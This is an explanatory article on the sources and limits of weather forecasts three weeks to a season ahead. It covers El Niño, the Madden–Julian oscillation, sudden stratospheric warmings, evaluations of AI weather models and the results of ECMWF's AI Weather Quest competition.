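The table shows that chance alone could explain the lack of rain. Nicholas Siler and colleagues (2017) tested another explanation in *Tropical Ocean Contributions to California's Surprisingly Dry El Niño of 2015/16*. They ran an atmospheric model 40 times with the observed sea temperatures and averaged the runs, which removes most of the chance variation and leaves the ocean's influence. The average for 2015–16 was drier in California than the averages for earlier strong El Niños, so sea temperatures had made less rain more likely. They traced the difference mainly to temperatures in the Indian Ocean and western Pacific, a pattern that most forecast models had failed to predict.

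But the simulated difference was smaller than the real one, so a substantial share was due to chance. Both explanations are probably partly right. Better forecasts of the other oceans would have lowered expectations for that winter, but no ocean forecast could have guaranteed the right result. The Niño-3.4 index also describes the slow component incompletely, because two events with the same index can have different temperatures elsewhere.

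For the winter of 2026–27, NOAA has again raised its odds of rain and snow across the southern states, according to CBS News' *What to know as "super El Niño" conditions take shape*. Some effects appeared before winter. By the beginning of November the Atlantic had produced only one hurricane, the fewest since 1925, according to The Watchers. El Niño suppresses Atlantic hurricanes by increasing the change of wind with height, which tears developing storms apart. Rainfall followed the usual El Niño pattern less closely. In October southern Brazil was wet, as usual, but neighbouring Uruguay was dry.

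### El Niño and the four questions

Forecasters know the present state of the Pacific well. Moored buoys, drifting floats and satellites measure its surface temperature, winds and stored heat, and the results are public within days. The remaining uncertainty is small but can matter in borderline cases, because NOAA may revise a value of the relative index for up to two months after first posting it.

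An established El Niño also usually lasts most of a year, and forecasters can anticipate how it will develop. Their accuracy depends more on the time of year than on how many months ahead they are forecasting. Forecasters predicting December conditions in July can usually work from an event that has already begun, but those predicting July conditions in February have to predict whether there will be an event at all.

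El Niño affects the planet's average temperature much more strongly than it affects rainfall in one part of California, because averaging over the globe removes most local weather. The global temperature response lags El Niño by about three months. Carbon Brief's analysis, which Keating describes, used this relationship to estimate a 96% chance that 2027 will be the warmest year on record. Much of that confidence comes from long-term warming rather than El Niño.

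In *The First Decade of Long-Lead U.S. Seasonal Forecasts*, Robert Livezey and Marina Timofeyeva (2008) checked more than ten years of NOAA's seasonal outlooks and found that nearly all the skill in the rainfall outlooks came from winters with a strong El Niño or La Niña. Forecasters call these winters windows of opportunity, a term for periods when an active slow component makes forecasts better than usual. In other years, the rainfall outlooks did little better than the long-term average.

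## The Madden–Julian oscillation: three to five weeks from tropical storms

El Niño can change the odds for a whole winter, but it develops too slowly to show which weeks are likely to be wettest. The Madden–Julian oscillation (MJO), which changes over weeks, is a vast area of heavy tropical rain that forms over the Indian Ocean and moves east into the Pacific, followed by an unusually dry area. Heavy rain returns to the Indian Ocean after roughly 30 to 60 days. The better models can now forecast the MJO three to five weeks ahead, although its effects outside the tropics are much harder to predict.

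The rain moves at about 5 metres per second, or 430 kilometres a day, so it takes about a month to travel from the western Indian Ocean to the date line. There it usually dies out over cooler water, while the accompanying winds continue around the equator.

Scientists do not fully understand why the storms stay together and move east. The review *Prediction of the Madden–Julian Oscillation* (Kim, Vitart and Waliser, 2018) describes two processes that help. The MJO's winds bring moist air into the region east of the storms, where new ones can then form. The sea surface there is also warmer, and it adds heat and moisture to the air. When researchers switched off the interaction between ocean and atmosphere in one American model, its MJO forecasts stayed useful for eight fewer days. *The role of the oceans for subseasonal prediction* (2026) also reports that an interactive ocean improves MJO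 forecasts beyond the seventh day, because the simulated storms move faster and are closer to their real positions.

### Two numbers and eight phases

Most forecasters track the MJO with the Real-time Multivariate MJO index (RMM), which Matthew Wheeler and Harry Hendon introduced in 2004. It combines the wind at about 1.5 kilometres, the wind at about 12 kilometres, and the infrared radiation that escapes to space, all along the equator. The radiation is a stand-in for rain, because tall storm clouds have cold tops that emit little of it. Wheeler and Hendon identified the two patterns that best describe how these quantities vary together. The index consists of two numbers, RMM1 and RMM2, which measure how closely each day's anomalies match those patterns.

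Forecasters plot RMM1 and RMM2 as a point on a diagram. The point's distance from the centre, √(RMM1² + RMM2²), gives the strength of the MJO, and its direction gives the position of the storms. As the storms move east, the point travels anticlockwise through eight phases, each covering 45 degrees. According to the NOAA Climate Prediction Center's *MJO Index Information* (2019), each phase corresponds to an approximate location. The rain is over the Indian Ocean in phases 2 and 3, around Indonesia in 4 and 5, and over the western Pacific in 6 and 7. Phases 8 and 1 cover the Atlantic and Africa. If a full cycle takes 48 days, each phase lasts six days.

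To score forecasts at a given lead time, meteorologists calculate a correlation that uses both numbers:

r = Σ(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / √[Σ(a₁² + a₂²) × Σ(b₁² + b₂²)]

Here a₁ and a₂ are the observed values, b₁ and b₂ are the forecast values, and the sums run over all the forecasts. By convention, forecasts are skilful while r stays above 0.5.

This is a lenient threshold. If every forecast had the right strength but was off in direction by an angle θ, r would equal cos θ. Forecasts that always lagged by 60 degrees, or eight days in a 48-day cycle, would therefore score 0.5. The correlation also doesn't measure strength, so halving every forecast value would leave it unchanged.

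As with daily weather, a full-strength MJO forecast with a correlation of 0.5 is no better than always predicting the average, which means predicting no MJO.

The index also depends more on the winds than on the radiation, so Kim and colleagues warn that a model can score well while predicting the rain badly.

### How forecasts have improved

Until about 2008, statistical methods often predicted the MJO better than physical models did. In an international comparison from around 2009, most models made useful forecasts two to three weeks ahead in the northern winter. The model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) extended its useful forecasts by about a day per year between 2002 and 2011. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to better representation of physical processes, including a change in 2008 that made simulated storms more sensitive to the moisture of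 the surrounding air. Better starting conditions also helped, but finer resolution made little difference.

*The WWRP/WCRP S2S project and its achievements* (Vitart, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared the models that forecasting centres used in 2015 with those of 2023. The newer versions' useful range was three days longer on average, and because both were tested on the same past winters, easier cases can't explain the gain. By the time of the review, the useful range of operational models varied from 10 to 38 days. In the northern summer, however, the rain also moves north over Asia, and forecasts of that movement are useful for no more than two weeks.

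Researchers estimate the theoretical limit as they do for daily weather, by treating one model run as reality. Early estimates were three to four weeks for high-level winds and about two weeks for rain. By 2014, estimates for the RMM index had reached six to seven weeks. These estimates use different measures, but the earlier models also simulated the MJO poorly, and the current estimate could change again as models improve.

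The range also depends on the state of the tropics when the forecast begins. In the same kind of test, strong MJO events are predictable for 35 to 45 days and weak ones for 20 to 30. An Australian model's actual forecasts were useful for 31 days when winds in the tropical stratosphere blew from the east, but for only 23 when they blew from the west. Forecasters can therefore identify in advance some periods when forecasts are likely to be useful for longer.

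### Tests of machine learning

In *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction*, de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology tested two AI weather models, FourCastNetV2 and GraphCast, well beyond the ten days or so they were designed for. In 456 forecasts from 1981 to 2018, FourCastNetV2 predicted the MJO best for the first 15 days. After that, the average of nine runs of the bureau's physical model was better. Both AI models were trained on most of those years, so the team added 60 forecasts from 2022 to mid-2024. FourCastNetV2 still matched individual runs of a newer physical model after the first week, but GraphCast did much worse than before. Both results are uncertain because the later period included few MJO events.

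ECMWF has since developed a model specifically for forecasts two to six weeks ahead. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) adapted one of the centre's shorter-range AI models to step forward one day at a time instead of six hours, so errors have fewer steps in which to accumulate. The new model also predicts the radiation escaping to space, so they could test the rain-related part of the index separately from the winds. They kept 2007–2011 out of the training data and ran ten-member ensemble forecasts from five dates in each month of those years.

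AIFS-SUBS improved on the centre's physical model mostly in the rain-related part of the index, which it predicted for 33 days before the correlation fell to 0.5, compared with 25 days for the physical model. On the full index it was at least as good at every lead time, but on a score for probability forecasts the difference was not statistically significant after day 12.

Schloer and colleagues caution that their five-year test period contains few independent MJO events, and that the result may depend on the period. The test included 300 forecasts, but five years have room for only about 40 cycles of 45 days, so neighbouring forecasts often covered the same event. The confidence intervals come from resampling the start dates, and will be too narrow if the method treats overlapping forecasts as independent. The model also learned from years both before and after the test period, which makes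 the test easier than predicting an unseen future.

AI can also correct the output of physical models. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) corrects forecasts from three centres and extends their useful range by two to eight days. ECMWF's forecasts gained the most, going from 18 days to 26. But the 2018 review had already reported 28 days for an ECMWF model at a stricter threshold of 0.6, so the 18-day starting point is suspiciously low.

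The choice of index can affect how far ahead forecasts are useful more than the choice of model does. In *A more predictable Madden-Julian Oscillation index derived from Koopman spectral analysis*, Valva and Gerber (2026) built an alternative to the RMM index from the same wind and radiation data by looking for a pattern that repeats as steadily as possible. The pattern they found has a period of about 50 days. They forecast it by finding similar conditions in 2000–2019 and checking what happened next. In the winters of 2021 to 2024, this simple method gave useful forecasts up to 46 days ahead for the new index and 11 days ahead for the RMM index. Operational models gave useful forecasts of the RMM index up to 13 to 35 days ahead, depending on the model.

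Each value of the new index depends on the preceding 64 days of data, so when a forecaster predicts it 46 days ahead, about 18 of those days are already in the past. This overlap probably explains part of the 46-day range. The two indices correlate at only 0.51, and when Valva and Gerber used their forecasts of the new index to estimate the RMM index, the useful range was again 11 days. The new index may suit users who need to anticipate broad wet and dry spells, but it does not extend forecasts of the MJO's daily movements to six weeks.

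### Effects on cyclones and distant weather

Tropical cyclones form more often where the MJO increases rainfall and less often where it reduces it, so the area of greatest risk moves east with the rain. To test whether their model reproduces this, Schloer and colleagues counted simulated tropical storms in each MJO phase from June to November. The AI and physical models both matched the main observed pattern. They agreed less well with observations in parts of the Pacific, where observations show more storms in the south during phases 2 and 3 and fewer in the northwest during phases 6 and 7. The test does not show whether the models can predict individual storms.

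Like El Niño, the MJO affects the middle latitudes by setting off large atmospheric waves. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) identifies these as Rossby waves. El Niño's heating stays in roughly the same place for months, whereas the MJO's moves. In phase 2, the Indian Ocean is wetter than normal and the western Pacific is drier. By phase 6, about 24 days later in a 48-day cycle, the pattern has reversed. A forecast that puts the storms in the wrong place can therefore predict the wrong kind of weather thousands of kilometres away.

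Most physical models weaken the MJO too quickly, often within the first week. One likely reason is that their atmosphere is too dry over the Indian Ocean and western Pacific, so the MJO's winds bring too little moisture to the region ahead of the storms. Developers can strengthen the simulated MJO by changing how a model represents storm clouds, but this often makes its average rainfall less realistic. GraphCast, by contrast, makes the MJO too strong after two weeks.

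A weaker MJO releases less heat and so produces weaker Rossby waves. Vitart and colleagues report that forecast models underestimate the MJO's effects over the North Pacific, the Atlantic and Europe, and that researchers have not yet found all the causes. It is also unclear how much these errors matter in practice. One study they cite found that the errors may do only modest harm to monthly forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that strongly influences European winters.

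### Getting past Indonesia

The MJO often weakens and sometimes breaks up when it reaches Indonesia and the neighbouring islands, which meteorologists call the Maritime Continent. Mountains there disrupt the winds, strong daily storms develop over the land, and the islands interrupt the exchange of heat and moisture between sea and air.

Models exaggerate this effect. Kim and colleagues describe a comparison of events that were already active over the Indian Ocean when the forecast began. About 10% of observed events failed to reach the western Pacific within 30 days, but in ten forecasting models the share was 19% to 46%, depending on the model.

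The difficulty probably comes from faults in the models rather than a limit on predictability. When one model run is treated as reality, forecasts that start with the storms over the Indian Ocean do about as well as those that start elsewhere. The work of Zhou and colleagues also suggests this, because their neural network helped ECMWF's forecasts carry the storms past the islands, and it could not have learned to correct purely random errors.

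### Can something be a source of predictability if it must itself be predicted?

Chidong Zhang, a scientist at NOAA, has questioned treating the MJO as a source of predictability. In a conference talk, *Sources of MJO and S2S Predictability* (Zhang, 2024), he pointed out that the supposed sources of predictability for the coming weeks and months are the same phenomena that forecasters are trying to predict. Even if the MJO explains why rainfall is predictable, the MJO's own predictability still needs explaining. In a second talk, *Sources of S2S and MJO predictability* (Zhang, 2024), he argued that in models combining the atmosphere and ocean, the primary sources of predictability are the initial conditions and the laws of physics. Nobody yet knows which parts of the initial conditions matter most for the MJO.

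The term "source" suited older seasonal forecasts better. According to the National Academies' *Sources of Subseasonal to Seasonal Predictability*, a chapter of their 2016 review, scientists once called seasonal forecasting a boundary-value problem. They treated the ocean as an outside influence on the atmosphere. A modern combined model predicts the ocean too, and the MJO was always part of the atmosphere.

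Some information in the initial conditions stays useful for longer than the rest. The position of a single thunderstorm stops mattering within hours, but the position of the MJO can still help a forecaster weeks later. Although the MJO doesn't exist independently of the atmosphere, calling it a source of predictability identifies a part of today's atmosphere that is worth measuring carefully. The claim is testable because it requires the MJO to remain predictable for longer than the daily weather it influences. The MJO meets this requirement, since it is predictable three to five weeks ahead, compared with about two for daily weather.

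The practical problem remains, because errors in predicting the MJO carry over into the weather forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecast of the MJO has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, and that the MJO accounts for 10% of the variance of weekly rainfall somewhere. If the MJO is the only thing the forecaster can predict, the correlation between forecast and actual rainfall is at most 0.6 × √0.1, or 0.19, so the forecast accounts for less than 4% of the variance in rainfall.

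Zhang's objection is strongest where the MJO depends on the weather it is supposed to help predict. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment with the ECMWF model in which suppressing the influence of the middle latitudes on the tropics cut the useful range of MJO forecasts from 28 days to 22. Keeping the middle latitudes close to the weather that actually occurred raised the range to 40 days, but no forecaster could do this in practice because it requires knowing the future weather. Some of the uncertainty about the MJO therefore comes from mid-latitude weather that nobody can predict beyond about two weeks.

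### What the MJO adds to a forecast

Forecasters know the present state of an active MJO well, and the NOAA Climate Prediction Center publishes diagrams of its recent path. The start of a new event is harder to detect and predict. Peng, Mu and Li attribute this difficulty largely to sparse observations over the tropical oceans and to complicated interactions between large-scale and small-scale motions.

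Unlike an ocean anomaly, the MJO persists as a moving pattern. In a steady 48-day cycle, the index is uncorrelated with its value 12 days later and has the opposite sign after 24 days. A forecast that assumes present conditions will last is therefore useless after the first week or so. Forecasters have to predict the MJO's movement, which is regular enough to follow for several weeks when the MJO is strong.

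The MJO's link to rainfall and cyclones is clear in the tropics but much less dependable elsewhere. Even in the tropics, a better MJO forecast does not guarantee better forecasts overall. AIFS-SUBS gained eight days of lead time on the rain-related part of the MJO index, yet from the third week onwards its tropical forecasts of most surface and lower-atmosphere variables were no better than the physical model's. An active MJO can also make forecasting harder. Jones (2018), in *The Madden–Julian Oscillation, Forecast Initialization, and Subseasonal Predictability*, cites earlier work in which small initial errors grew quickly during active periods and spread to the middle latitudes.

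The long-term average is easy to beat in one respect, because it combines all eight phases of the MJO and ignores the current one. Forecasts of the MJO index beat it for several weeks. Forecasts of local rainfall or temperature usually improve on it much less, and a useful improvement is most likely when a strong MJO is already under way.

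## Sudden stratospheric warmings: a signal that appears only after the event begins

A sudden stratospheric warming starts about 30 kilometres above the Arctic, in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The polar air there can warm by around 50 °C within a few days, and the winds around the pole reverse. The lower stratosphere then stays disturbed for weeks, which changes the odds of cold and wet weather below. Forecasters can rarely predict a warming more than one or two weeks ahead, so it improves their forecasts most after it has begun.

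### How waves break the polar vortex

The Arctic stratosphere cools in the darkness of winter, and the temperature contrast with lower latitudes produces a ring of strong westerly winds around the pole, the polar vortex. Below the stratosphere, mountain ranges and the contrast between cold land and warmer ocean create waves thousands of kilometres long. Some of these waves travel up into the stratosphere, growing as the air gets thinner. Air at 30 kilometres is about 1/22 as dense as air at 10, so a wave that lost no energy between those heights would become nearly five times larger (the square root of 22).

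When the waves are large enough, they overturn and break, like ocean waves on a beach. This slows the westerly winds, and air sinks over the pole. Sinking air warms by almost 10 °C per kilometre because the pressure around it rises, so a descent of about five kilometres can account for 50 °C of warming. Meteorologists usually count an event as a major warming when the average wind at 60°N, about 30 kilometres up, changes from westerly to easterly. The vortex either moves off the pole or splits in two.

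The reversal also helps explain why the disturbance moves down and lasts. These long waves can travel upwards only through westerly winds. Once the higher winds are easterly, new waves break lower and weaken the winds there. The lower stratosphere gains and loses heat slowly, so it takes weeks to return to normal, and meanwhile fewer waves reach the air above it. Rupp, Spaeth and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Polar Vortex Predictability Following Sudden Stratospheric Warming Events*, found that forecasts of the polar stratosphere differ less from one another than usual for several weeks after a warming.

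Estimates of how often major warmings occur range from one every two winters to two every three. They are much rarer in the southern hemisphere, where the only one observed by 2020 was in September 2002.

### Effects on the weather below

After a warming, surface air pressure tends to rise over the Arctic and fall over the Atlantic farther south, a pattern called the negative phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation. The jet stream shifts south and carries Atlantic storms towards Spain, Portugal and the Mediterranean, while cold, dry weather becomes more likely in northern Europe. Siberia also tends to be colder than usual, while northeastern Canada and the Middle East tend to be warmer.

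Scientists are still working out how the disturbance reaches the ground. Domeisen, Butler and colleagues, in *The Role of the Stratosphere in Subseasonal to Seasonal Prediction*, measured how Arctic air pressure at each height varies with the temperature of the lower stratosphere. The pressure change peaked at around 16 kilometres and again at the surface. If air moving into the polar stratosphere were the only cause, the change would be smallest at the surface, so processes in the lower atmosphere must amplify it. The surface response was strongest about three days after the temperature change above and lasted up to 60 days, longer than the disturbance in the stratosphere.

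### Predictability before and after a warming

The stratosphere is normally easier to forecast than the troposphere, the weather layer below it. *The role of the stratosphere in subseasonal to seasonal prediction part I* (Domeisen, Butler and colleagues, 2020) tested nine forecasting systems on past winters. Forecasts of pressure patterns at about 20 kilometres kept a correlation above 0.6 for 16 days on average, compared with about 8 days in the middle of the troposphere.

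Warmings are an exception because they develop abruptly. For 11 events between 1996 and 2010, Domeisen and colleagues counted the share of ensemble members (the individual runs in a set of forecasts) that predicted the event within three days of its date. The share reached half only at lead times of ten days or less, and it was under 10% beyond 25 days. In most systems, it exceeded the false-alarm rate up to about 15 days ahead. Events in which the vortex split seemed harder to predict than those in which it moved off the pole, but the sample included only five splits and six displacements.

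Some warmings can be predicted earlier than others. In *Which Stratospheric Sudden Warming Events are Most Predictable?*, Chwat, Garfinkel and colleagues compared ten events from 1999 to 2009 and found one that models could predict more than 20 days ahead. The more predictable events tended to be strong and to follow a strong pulse of waves. They also tended to occur when winds in the lower tropical stratosphere were easterly and when the Madden–Julian oscillation was bringing heavy rain to the western Pacific. Such conditions can change the odds of a warming several weeks ahead, but they don't determine its date. El Niño is a less certain guide. Two of the forecasting systems that Domeisen and colleagues examined produced a weaker vortex during El Niño than during La Niña, but the opposite happened in the real winters of the test period.

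Once the vortex has weakened, forecasts of surface conditions can improve. Domeisen and colleagues compared forecasts started when the vortex was unusually weak with forecasts started on the same dates in years when it was neither weak nor strong. The weak-vortex forecasts of temperature three to four weeks ahead correlated better with observations over eastern Russia, the central United States and the Middle East, although only about half the models showed a statistically significant gain in each region. The models also predicted the large-scale pressure pattern around the Arctic somewhat better. These gains were modest. *Enhanced seasonal forecast skill following stratospheric sudden warmings* (Sigmond, Scinocca and colleagues, 2013) had also found modest gains, using a single model.

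The correlation fell over Europe, even though the effects of warmings are best known there. The boundary between cold in the north and warmth in the south runs across the continent, so a small error in its position can make a forecast wrong. The cold reached farther west in the models than in the observations. The drop was significant in only three of eight models, and with so few events it could partly be due to chance.

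### The SNAPSI experiment on February 2018

The winds in the Arctic stratosphere reversed on 12 February 2018. By the end of the month, freezing air from Siberia had spread across Europe, bringing heavy snow, travel disruption and deaths. The British press called the cold spell the "Beast from the East". Spain and Portugal then had record rainfall in March.

Dai, Hitchcock and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing stratospheric contributions to subseasonal predictions of precipitation*, tested how much of that rain the warming could explain. They used 45-day forecasts from a project called SNAPSI (Stratospheric Nudging And Predictable Surface Impacts), in which eight models started from two dates, 25 January and 8 February. Each model ran 50 forecasts from each date with each of three versions of the stratosphere, for a total of 2,400. In the first version, the stratosphere evolved freely, as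 in an ordinary forecast. In the second, the modellers continually adjusted its average state at each latitude to match what actually happened. In the third, the control, they adjusted it to the normal state for the time of year, so there was no warming.

The table gives the results for Spain and Portugal over the 25 days after the warming. The rainfall anomalies are differences from the control forecasts.

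| Start date | Stratosphere | Average rainfall anomaly (mm a day) | Chance of at least as much rain as fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Normal | 0 | 4% |
| 25 January | Free | −0.3 | 5% |
| 25 January | Observed | +0.6 | 8% |
| 8 February | Normal | 0 | 3% |
| 8 February | Free | +0.4 | 5% |
| 8 February | Observed | +0.5 | 6% |

The ordinary forecasts from 25 January, 18 days before the event, missed the warming. On average they predicted a colder Arctic stratosphere, with dry weather in Spain and Portugal and wet weather in Scandinavia, the opposite of what happened. Giving the same models the observed stratosphere reversed the predicted rainfall pattern. By 8 February, the ordinary forecasts correctly predicted both the warming and the rainfall pattern.

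However, the observed rainfall anomaly was 2.4 millimetres a day, or 60 millimetres over the whole period, about four times the average in the forecasts with the observed stratosphere. To check whether the models were responding too weakly, Dai and colleagues fitted a straight line relating rainfall to the temperature of the lower Arctic stratosphere in 46 warmings since 1950. For a warming like that of 2018, the line gives an extra 0.6 millimetres a day, with an uncertainty of 0.4, so the models had responded about as strongly as past events would suggest. Only about a quarter of the anomaly was expected from the stratosphere, and most of the rest was probably chance variation in the weather below.

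The warming nevertheless doubled the chance of such extreme rain. A small change in the average can have a large effect on rare events. Suppose rainfall follows a normal distribution and an anomaly of at least 2.4 millimetres a day has a 4% chance without a warming. That threshold is 1.75 standard deviations above average, so one standard deviation is 1.37 millimetres a day. If the warming raises the average by 0.6 millimetres a day and changes nothing else, the threshold is only 1.31 standard deviations above the new average. The chance of exceeding it rises to about 9%, close to the models' 8%.

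So the warming can account for only a small part of the rain that fell and still make that much rain twice as common. Even with the observed stratosphere, 92% of the forecasts from 25 January had less rain than fell. A forecaster who knew exactly what the stratosphere would do could have warned of a higher risk, but would still have expected a much less extreme month.

The warming also did not determine when the rain came. In the average forecast, wet weather reached Spain and Portugal almost immediately after the winds reversed, but in reality it took about 15 days. Most models produced some individual forecasts that matched the delay, so it was within the range of normal variation. The models were less accurate farther north, where they appear to have exaggerated the rise in Arctic air pressure.

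The 2018 warming was only moderately strong, but the weather that followed was among the most extreme after any warming on record. Researchers often study such cases because of the damage the weather caused, which can make the stratosphere look more influential than it usually is.

### When a warming has little effect

About a third of warmings do not strongly affect the surface in the usual way, according to Nebel, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) in *The predictability of the downward vs. non-downward propagation of sudden stratospheric warmings*. They tested seven models on 16 events between 1998 and 2022. The models could predict which warmings would strongly affect the lower stratosphere, at around 16 kilometres, but were poor at predicting which would go on to affect the weather. Effects tended to be stronger when the vortex split. Warmings that were easier to predict were no more likely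 to affect the surface.

Some of the warmings without a visible effect may have had the usual one, hidden by chance variations in the weather. In the rainfall example, the warming shifts the average by 0.44 standard deviations. Even if every warming had this effect, Spain and Portugal would still be drier than the no-warming average after 33% of them. This is close to Nebel and colleagues' figure of a third only by coincidence, because they judged events by a different measure. But the calculation shows that models might never identify all the exceptions in advance, however good they become.

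### Warmings in an AI model

Schloer and colleagues also tested AIFS-SUBS, their AI model for forecasts two to six weeks ahead, on the warming of January 2009. In forecasts started on 13 January, about 11 days before the winds reversed, half of the AI model's members predicted the reversal, while none of the members of ECMWF's physical model did.

They present the 2009 result as an example, and the test period contained only four warmings. It does not show that the AI model generally predicts warmings earlier, because the two models were about equally good overall at forecasting the northern stratosphere.

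To get a larger sample, the team counted all the warmings that each model produced in its winter forecasts, whether or not they happened in reality. AIFS-SUBS produced 112, of which 49% had a strong surface effect by a standard criterion. The physical model produced 98, of which 51% did. In both models, northern Europe was on average cold and dry after a warming, and southern Europe was warm and wet. The AI model has therefore learned a realistic link between the stratosphere and the weather, at least on average, though this is a different skill from predicting when a particular warming will occur.

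### The winter of 2025–26

On 11 November 2025, The Watchers' *Early stratospheric warming in late November could disrupt the polar vortex* (2025) described model forecasts of a warming about two weeks later, which would make cold and snow more likely in parts of North America and possibly Europe in December. Nine days later, The Watchers' *Rare sudden stratospheric warming forecast to develop over the Arctic* (2025) stated that Arctic air would move south and bring below-average temperatures across the United States. That was too confident, since many warmings have little effect on the surface.

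A warming did occur in November. In early January, The Watchers' *Polar Vortex disruption expected after January stratospheric warming* (2026) reported forecasts of another for mid-January, and a later report said a further reversal was expected between 28 February and 1 March. These reports are not evidence of skill, because they do not compare the forecasts with the weather that followed. A proper test would also need to include predicted warmings that never happened.

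### A window of opportunity

Warmings are the clearest example of a window of opportunity because forecasters can see when one begins. Once the winds reverse, the following weeks are likely to be more predictable than usual in some regions. *Enhanced long-range forecast skill in boreal winter following stratospheric strong vortex conditions* reports that an unusually strong vortex can also improve forecasts, although Domeisen and colleagues found that these gains varied more between models than those after warmings.

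The value of a window is easy to miss in average scores. In the rainfall example, a warming raises the chance of a wet period (the wettest third) from 33% to 50% and lowers the chance of a dry one to 19%. These odds are almost the same as those in the first section's outlook, which had an RPSS of 0.10. If two warmings occur every three winters and their effects last 60 days, which is a generous assumption, the window would be open for about a quarter of the time from November to March. If forecasts had no skill in the rest of the season, the average RPSS would be only about 0.025.

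### Warmings and the four questions

Satellites and weather balloons observe the stratosphere every day, so forecasters know its present state well. They can tell within days that a warming has occurred and how far down the disturbance has reached.

The stratosphere's persistence depends on whether a sudden warming has started. Once disturbed, the lower stratosphere recovers slowly and fairly predictably, but a normal polar vortex can break down within days. The waves that can break it come from the weather below, which is hard to predict more than two weeks ahead. Forecasters can usually see El Niño coming earlier, from the heat stored below the ocean surface.

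Sudden stratospheric warmings explain little of the variation in local weather over a whole winter. If a quarter of all 25-day periods followed a warming, and each warming added 0.6 millimetres of rain a day in Spain and Portugal, knowing whether one had occurred would account for only about 3.5% of the variance in rainfall there. The effect on Arctic air pressure is stronger because the Arctic is closer to the source and the pressure is averaged over a large area.

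Whether this information beats the baseline depends on place and time. After the vortex weakens, it improves temperature forecasts in parts of Asia and North America, but the evidence for Europe is poor. Forecasting systems that represent the stratosphere in more detail also tend to predict the weather below more accurately, but this may be because they are better models in other respects. Schloer and colleagues tested the effect more directly by training AIFS-SUBS with and without extra stratospheric levels. The extra levels significantly improved forecasts at heights of about 12 to 20 kilometres. In the middle and lower parts of the weather layer, the gain was 1% to 2% in the northern winter, with little difference in other seasons and regions.

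## What the slow components deliver together, three and four weeks ahead

A forecast for the third or fourth week ahead draws on El Niño, the Madden–Julian oscillation (MJO) and the stratosphere, along with any information from soil, snow and sea ice, so its score measures their combined effect. The best public test is the AI Weather Quest, a real-time competition that ECMWF began in August 2025. In its first two seasons, only a handful of entries beat the long-term average. The winner, MicroDuet, did so by using machine learning to correct errors in ECMWF's physical model.

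### How the competition works

Each week the teams forecast average temperature, average sea-level pressure and total rainfall for two seven-day periods, days 19–25 and days 26–32. For every cell of a global grid, they give the probability of each of five categories, which for temperature range from the coldest fifth of past weeks to the warmest. The category boundaries come from the same time of year in the previous 20 years, so each category has a baseline probability of 20%.

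ECMWF's *Evaluation System* sets out the scoring. Pressure forecasts count everywhere, but temperature and rainfall forecasts count only over land, and rainfall forecasts for the driest deserts don't count at all. The measure is the ranked probability skill score (RPSS), with five categories instead of three. A team that enters 20% for every category scores zero, the same as the baseline.

Teams in the competition submit their forecasts before the weather happens and must use the same model for all 13 weeks of a season to earn a season score. These rules make the competition a tougher test than the retrospective trials used to support many claims about long-range forecasts.

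### What the scores mean

If a forecaster's stated probabilities are correct, the expected score is

RPSS = average of Σ(F − c)² / 0.80

where F is the forecast probability of falling below a boundary, c is the baseline probability (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8), and the sum covers the four boundaries. The 0.80 is the baseline's average error. The table shows how far the probabilities have to move from 20% to earn a given score, assuming that they rise in equal steps from the coldest category to the warmest and that every forecast leans equally far one way or the other.

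| RPSS | Coldest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Warmest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.03 | 14% | 17% | 20% | 23% | 26% |
| 0.07 | 11% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 14% | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| 0.13 | 7% | 14% | 20% | 26% | 33% |

A score of 0.10 corresponds to raising the chance of a very warm week from 20% to 31%. Improving the score by 30%, to 0.13, adds less than two percentage points to that chance, because the score depends on the square of the shift from 20%. Real forecasts are less uniform, and a forecaster could also average 0.10 by giving the warmest category 36% half the time and giving every category 20% the rest of the time.

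For normally distributed weather, a score of 0.10 means the forecast accounts for about 17% of the variance. The first section's example forecast, for a single week three weeks ahead, accounted for 13% of the variance, which would score about 0.07.

Forecasters who shift their probabilities as far as in the 0.10 row score −0.10 if the shifts contain no information. Small ensembles also lose points, because the share of runs in each category varies by chance. An ensemble of M runs with no information about the coming weather scores −1/M on average, or −0.10 for ten runs and −0.01 for a hundred. The competition doesn't adjust for ensemble size. In an earlier comparison of physical models, ECMWF's *The AI Weather Quest* reported that this adjustment lifted the Korean and Japanese systems above the baseline for temperature and pressure, though most systems still fell below it for rainfall.

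### Results of the first year

*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models beat the long-term average at both lead times in the first season, September to November 2025. Seven did in the second season, December to February. MicroDuet led at both lead times in both seasons. It came from MicroEnsemble, a team led by Microsoft with members from several universities.

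The increase from five to seven is weak evidence of progress because more models took part. In *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*, Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2026) count 13 models eligible for a full season score in the first season and 18 in the second, so the share that beat the baseline stayed just under 40%. This share is approximate because Talib and colleagues give a higher total of 39 eligible models over the two seasons. By either count, most models failed to beat an entry of 20% everywhere at both lead times.

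The winter results were close at the top. LP, a team from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, came second at three weeks and third at four, according to an ECMWF press release (2026). Its rainfall method added fewer than 100 lines of code and ran in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer. ECMWF's own AI team finished one place behind LP at both lead times. ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026) lists seven teams above the baseline, and at least two others among them also had the backing of a national weather service or a large technology company.

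MicroEnsemble is not among the top scorers for March to May 2026. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* names CMAandFDU (the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University), SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42, without giving ranks or scores. In a press release of 30 October, the Chinese green-technology company Envision (2026) announced that its Tianji model had come first for days 19–25 on all three variables in the "latest edition" of the competition. That probably means June to August, but this is the company's own claim, which is weaker evidence than an official ranking.

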